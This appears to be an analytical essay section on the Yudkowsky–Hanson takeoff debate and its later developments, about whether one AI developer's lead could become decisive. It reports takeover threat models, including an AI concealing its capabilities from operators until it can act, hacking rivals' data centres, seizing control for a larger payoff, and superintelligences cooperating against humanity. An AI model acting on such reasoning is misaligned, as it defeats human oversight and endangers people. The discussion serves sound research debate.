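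Released models may also be a poor guide to the systems companies have internally. METR's study of Anthropic drew on unreleased systems, and Anthropic said it had redacted evidence because publishing it could help other developers go faster. Yudkowsky predicted that leading projects would behave this way, and outsiders could miss a growing lead as a result. METR's estimate of the recent speed-up was higher for Anthropic's models alone than for a sample that included other developers. That would fit a leader whose gains are not spreading to other developers, but the uncertainty is wide enough that the difference may not be real.

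### From greater ability to control

Hanson doubted that a project would turn even a lasting lead into domination. In *Total Tech Wars*, a post of 29 November 2008, he argued that people can describe any new technology as a war, and that the description can come true if a substantial group believes it. He said that most competition takes place under a system of peace and property, in which the winners rarely do the losers much harm. He granted that a group making the last breakthrough in brain emulation, when computers were already cheap, could gain enormous wealth and might use it for military purposes. But he asked why this technology should differ from every other large one.

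Yudkowsky answered with an example in which an AI that does not share human goals has just gained a decisive advantage. It can share its technology and trade, for a payoff of 10, or take over the universe, for a payoff of 1,000. The example explains why such an AI would use its advantage, but Yudkowsky assumes in it that the AI has one, which is the point Hanson disputed.

Governments might also step in. Carl Shulman, whom Hanson quotes in the same post, very much doubted that an American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave such a project to a private firm. The lead would then belong to a state with an army and a large economy. Kokotajlo instead imagines a company, or the AIs it has built, gaining control of a government from within through lobbying and activism, without having to fight it.

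A leader would also have to bargain with its suppliers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. If the leading AI company wanted more of these machines on its own terms, ASML could hold out for a large share of the profits, or wait a few months and sell to the runner-up. Suppliers therefore have real bargaining power over a leader that is only a few months ahead, unless it can stop the runner-up from ever catching up or can make its computers in an entirely different way.

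Yudkowsky had the second possibility in mind when he chose protein structure prediction as his hypothetical AI's first step towards molecular factories. In November 2020 AlphaFold 2, a specialised system from Google's AI company DeepMind, largely solved the problem for single proteins and finished far ahead of every other entrant in the field's main contest. In July 2021 David Baker's group at the University of Washington published a system that came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy, and DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 2 the same month. By 2022 OpenFold, an academic project, had matched AlphaFold 2 with a version trained from scratch.

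This history fits each man's scenario only in part. In the most global takeoff Yudkowsky could describe, nobody would solve 90% of the protein problem before somebody else had solved 88%. DeepMind's margin in 2020 was much larger, so a single team can make a big jump on a hard scientific problem. But Hanson's account allows for jumps in narrow products, and this one spread to other groups within two years, largely because DeepMind published. The jump also gave DeepMind no power over its rivals. Yudkowsky's plan also calls for designing proteins that assemble themselves into a factory, which goes far beyond predicting a protein's shape and has not been done.

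The plan would also use up a short lead quickly. The fastest commercial laboratories that could make the proteins took 72 hours to deliver, so an AI seven days ahead could receive two batches before its rival reached the same stage. The AI would have to get the design almost right without experiments. An attack through software would avoid the wait, because a more capable AI might be able to break into the computers its rival runs on. The leader would need a way to disable well-defended data centres and keep them disabled, which would lengthen its lead by a day for each day the rival lost, but it would not need molecular factories.

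## How Yudkowsky's position changed after 2013

Yudkowsky still expects a sufficiently capable AI to improve very quickly and then overpower everyone, including its developer. But he no longer thinks AI has to improve itself to reach human level fast. In 2013 he also thought a well-intentioned project might win if it had a large enough head start, but by 2022 he saw that head start mainly as the limited time the project would have before others caught up.

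### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Earlier versions of AlphaGo first studied games between human experts, but this one learned only by playing against itself. A neural network suggested moves, a search looked ahead to evaluate them, and the network then trained on the results, which improved its later suggestions. AlphaGo Zero was superhuman after three days of training and became the strongest version of AlphaGo to date.

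In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero's success as evidence against Hanson. People had built up knowledge of Go over centuries, and DeepMind got a better player by discarding all of it. In about two years, Go programs had gone from posing no threat to professionals to far surpassing them. Yudkowsky's case for FOOM had mostly been about self-improvement, but he now concluded that something resembling FOOM could happen without it. He admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo.

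AlphaGo Zero improved its play, but it did not change the learning method DeepMind's researchers had written. The result therefore supports Yudkowsky's view of how fast ability can rise, but is not evidence about the returns on cognitive reinvestment.

Hanson replied that simple, general tools had long been superhuman at particular tasks, such as sorting lists. He asked whether one small system could outdo the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. In his experience, software that does many things needs a complicated combination of many tools. He thought AlphaGo Zero was one more such tool and gave little evidence either way. He suggested looking instead at how complex the most capable broad systems turn out to be.

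By that test, Hanson's position has weakened. Large language models handle a very wide range of tasks, and much of their ability comes from one fairly simple design trained on enormous amounts of data. But Yudkowsky had also considered it significant that a single lab was ahead, which he attributed to Google's special chips, DeepMind's expertise, or both. That lead was short. In May 2018 Facebook released ELF OpenGo, an open-source program that used the same approach and had beaten professional players.

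### The error Yudkowsky admits

In an online conversation in September 2021, which MIRI published two months later, Yudkowsky (2021) said he had been surprised by how little complexity a system needs before it starts to generalise, and by how fast such systems improve with more computing power. He could now imagine developers scaling an AI to human level or somewhat beyond without recursive self-improvement, which he had once thought necessary. He also found it more plausible that AI would spend a while short of superintelligence before a FOOM started.

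A pause of that kind would probably shrink the leader's advantage. If AI stays near human level for a year, a rival that is six months behind will reach that level too, and several projects could be close together when self-improvement begins. Yudkowsky said only that it was not clear the pause would help.

In Ngo and Yudkowsky, a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo from the same month, Yudkowsky said that while arguing with Hanson he had concentrated too much on the most interesting way for AI capability to grow, and had let an audience that took Hanson seriously influence him. He had missed that Hanson's objections might fail earlier and in a duller way, when somebody used ten thousand chips on a problem and made progress. He still thought his argument about self-improvement was correct for the later stage it describes, and said that a sufficiently smart AI will FOOM if people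 lose control of it.

Ngo thought the argument had a more basic mistake, which was that it relied on an unstated premise that nothing else would come along to make self-improvement less relevant. He said that with this premise included, the argument was incorrect, rather than a correct argument about the wrong subject. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that people should learn to state such premises explicitly.

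Yudkowsky also told Ngo that he had always meant that self-improvement would carry AI far beyond human level, and had never said it was how AI would first become generally intelligent. This is hard to reconcile with his 2013 report, in which he wrote that an AI good at computer science but poor at much else might already be able to start an intelligence explosion. He also remarked that he had thought self-improvement would be necessary, which seems a more accurate account of his earlier view than what he told Ngo.

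### Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff

By 2021 the main critic of the idea of a sudden takeoff was Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had set out his view in the 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds". Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) consists of Yudkowsky's comments on that essay, followed by a debate between the two.

Christiano argued that a slightly worse version usually comes before any powerful technology. If a project can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, he reasoned, then six months earlier somebody could have raised half as much, trained an AI that would merely transform the world, and collected the profits. He accepted that jumps happen where few people have been trying, as with AlphaGo, which came when a large lab moved into a field that individual programmers had led. But he expected companies to have invested trillions of dollars in AI by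 the time it became decisive, leaving nobody an easy way to leap ahead.

His best-known prediction is that world output will double over some four-year period before it doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. World output now takes about 25 years to double.

He applied the same reasoning to self-improvement. If some AI could go through a FOOM in a day, a system built years earlier could have done it in a month, and would have gone first. This is a strong objection to Yudkowsky's local scenario, because the slower explosion would preempt the faster one.

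Christiano's version still gets very fast at the end. In his example, AI's doubling time falls from twelve months to six and then to three. If it kept halving, the whole process would end within two years. This is the p = 2 case of the seven-day example, so a lead of days could still become decisive. But by then several rich companies would have AIs of nearly equal ability, and governments would have seen years of upheaval.

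Yudkowsky answered that economic growth might stay at about 5% a year until everybody suddenly died. He gave several reasons why the weaker AIs in Christiano's story might have little visible effect:

- **Regulation.** Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the delay comes from getting permission to sell it. A better AI designer would hardly speed that up, whereas an AI that could build its own nanotechnology would not need permission.
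- **Concealment.** An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has good reason to wait. Once it can hide everything, it has good reason to act. A small gain in ability could therefore change its behaviour completely.
- **Missing pieces.** Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

These are reasonable reasons to doubt that GDP would give much warning. They give less support to the idea that one project would be far ahead, because regulators could be holding back two equally capable AIs, and both AIs could be hiding what they can do.

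Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's view predicted a dramatic end but made no distinctive predictions about what would come before it. Yudkowsky kept saying that events had caught his opponents unprepared, but he would not state his own expectations in advance. When Christiano asked whether the speed of AI progress could be measured, Yudkowsky doubted it. Asked about Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, he said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or if it leapt ahead in two.

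Christiano made a more definite forecast. He expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and then a large increase in the speed of programming, all well before anything drastic happened. That is roughly how things have gone. He also proposed as a milestone an AI that makes humans and AI together twice as good at improving AI, and METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled comes close to it. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that AI doing all of the AI research sounded like something that would happen after the world ended, but Claude already leads a sizeable share of Anthropic's AI research. None of this rules out a sudden end, but so far Christiano has described the years beforehand more accurately than Yudkowsky.

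Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, found Christiano more convincing on self-improvement. Yudkowsky's view depends on a wide gap between AI that helps a little with research and superintelligence, and Alexander saw no particular evidence for one. In his post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he also reported that users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave Christiano's prediction about world output a 69% chance. The figure had fallen about four points since before the debate, which Alexander took as a sign that Yudkowsky had persuaded some people. Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third.

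Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually found something to bet on. Yudkowsky thought it somewhat more likely that an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad within a few years. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. This slightly supports Yudkowsky's view of how fast AI would advance, but it does not test whether one AI can get far ahead of the others.

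### Whether there is a threshold

Four days after the debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky explained in a reply to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety research, how capable he thought an AI would have to be to start a FOOM (Bensinger, Tallinn and Yudkowsky). Yudkowsky imagined John von Neumann with access to his own source code, able to run some of his thoughts at high speed and test changes on copies of himself. He thought such a mind could very likely improve itself to superintelligence. He wrote that an AI well above that level was "clearly enough", but he was less sure about anything lower.

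In 2013 his median guess had been that less than John von Neumann's level of ability would be enough. That is compatible with his 2021 statement, in which he gave the level at which he felt confident, while still thinking the real threshold might be below human ability. But he now distinguished between an AI improving itself once it is smart enough and an AI improving because its developers give it more computing power. He said these were separate claims, even though the two might happen at almost the same time.

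Yudkowsky continued to use the reactor comparison. Christiano had argued that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that a reactor behaves very differently at a k of 0.999 than at a k of 1.001, and that the mediocre AI might come only a month or an hour earlier.

The comparison alone does not support such short times. If k is 1.001, the improvement per cycle doubles after about 693 cycles, which is 58 years if a cycle takes a month and less than twelve hours if it takes a minute. Alexander's problem with the analogy was different: he could find nothing in AI that corresponds to losing neutrons, so any AI able to keep improving itself would count as "critical" in some sense, however slowly it improved. Christiano argued in 2022 that humans and their tools already form a self-sustaining loop, which AI will gradually speed up as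 it takes over more of the work.

Nate Soares, who leads MIRI with Yudkowsky, put less weight on self-improvement in the same 2022 discussion. He thought self-improvement would start more easily in a cleanly designed mind than in a huge, opaque neural network, and that it might not matter until after the most dangerous period. He considered recursive self-improvement one sound argument for the conclusion he thought important, that a sufficiently smart AI would leave humans far behind. He still expected sudden jumps, like the one between chimpanzees and humans. He also guessed that he or Yudkowsky had failed to distinguish the threshold for self-improvement from other thresholds, and apologised for the confusion, though Yudkowsky himself made no such admission.

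The argument for a decisive lead changes if the jump comes from something other than recursive self-improvement. If an AI crosses the threshold because its developer trained a larger model, a rival with similar methods and enough chips could cross it soon afterwards, unless the first AI acts before then.

### From a head start to a deadline

In his 2013 sketch of a local takeoff, Yudkowsky assumed that the leading projects would keep most of their research secret, but by 2021 he was asking them to. In the September chat he said he wished DeepMind would let its researchers keep discoveries from the public, and from most of their colleagues, without damaging their careers. He argued that if companies stopped publishing only in the last months before artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI about as broadly capable as a human), almost everything needed to build it would already be public,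 and somebody else would need only three more months.

He also worried about theft. In 2008 he had argued that AIs of different designs would struggle to use one another's improvements, but a spy who copied an entire AI would not have that problem. He imagined DeepMind building AGI first and another developer following within a year, if nobody had already stolen the code. After two years the technology would begin to reach Facebook's AI lab, hobbyists, and intelligence agencies stealing copies from one another.

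Yudkowsky gave a similar estimate in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for pessimism that he published in June 2022. He wrote that five other developers will be able to destroy the world two years after the leading developer can. In several of his examples, Facebook's lab is only six months behind the leader.

Yudkowsky thought a six-month lead, 26 times the lead in his 2013 sketch, did not make victory easier, because the leader would be unable to use its most powerful AI safely. Letting the AI improve freely would mean losing control of it, and holding back would let a less careful developer catch up. He had come to see the lead as the time available for solving alignment, the problem of getting an AI to do what its developers intend.

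The leader would also have to use that time to stop everyone else. Yudkowsky called this a "pivotal act" and gave the example of destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He said he did not advocate this, and that the example slightly overstated how much power a leader would need. He argued that any AI capable of an act on that scale would also be able to kill everyone, so its developers would have to align it correctly at the first attempt.

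*AGI Ruin* therefore keeps the claim that superior ability leads to control over rivals, and the AI still gains that control by ordering proteins and building molecular factories. But its developer now has none of that control unless alignment succeeds. Yudkowsky told Ngo that the chance of an unexpected development saving humanity was below 10%, partly because people were poorly prepared to take advantage of one.

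On this view, his old dispute with Hanson about whether there would be one winner or many also matters less. Yudkowsky expected that if twenty superintelligences with different goals emerged together, they would cooperate with one another and not with humanity.

### The 2025 book

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that it makes no difference who builds superintelligence first if the developers use anything like current methods, because everyone would die whether the winner led by a week or by two years. MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 6*, part of the book's online supplement, adds that trying to counter, contain or keep up with a superintelligent AI would be risky. A runner-up therefore could not count on its own AI for protection.

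The supplement also includes a draft treaty. In 2021 Yudkowsky said that Earth would never coordinate well enough to shut down progress in computing. He wrote in *AGI Ruin* that restraint by the leading developers would only delay disaster unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide. His main proposal is now an international agreement to stop. This does not necessarily mean he has become more optimistic about governments, since he had already ruled out most of the alternatives.

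A reviewer for Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, called the book's central thesis unproven. The reviewer wrote that it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would really defeat humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. Christiano and Yudkowsky had disagreed in 2021 about that last question, which also affects how much a lead matters. If weaker AIs spend several years helping researchers with alignment, a careful developer could make good use of a six-month lead, and it would again matter who builds superhuman AI first.
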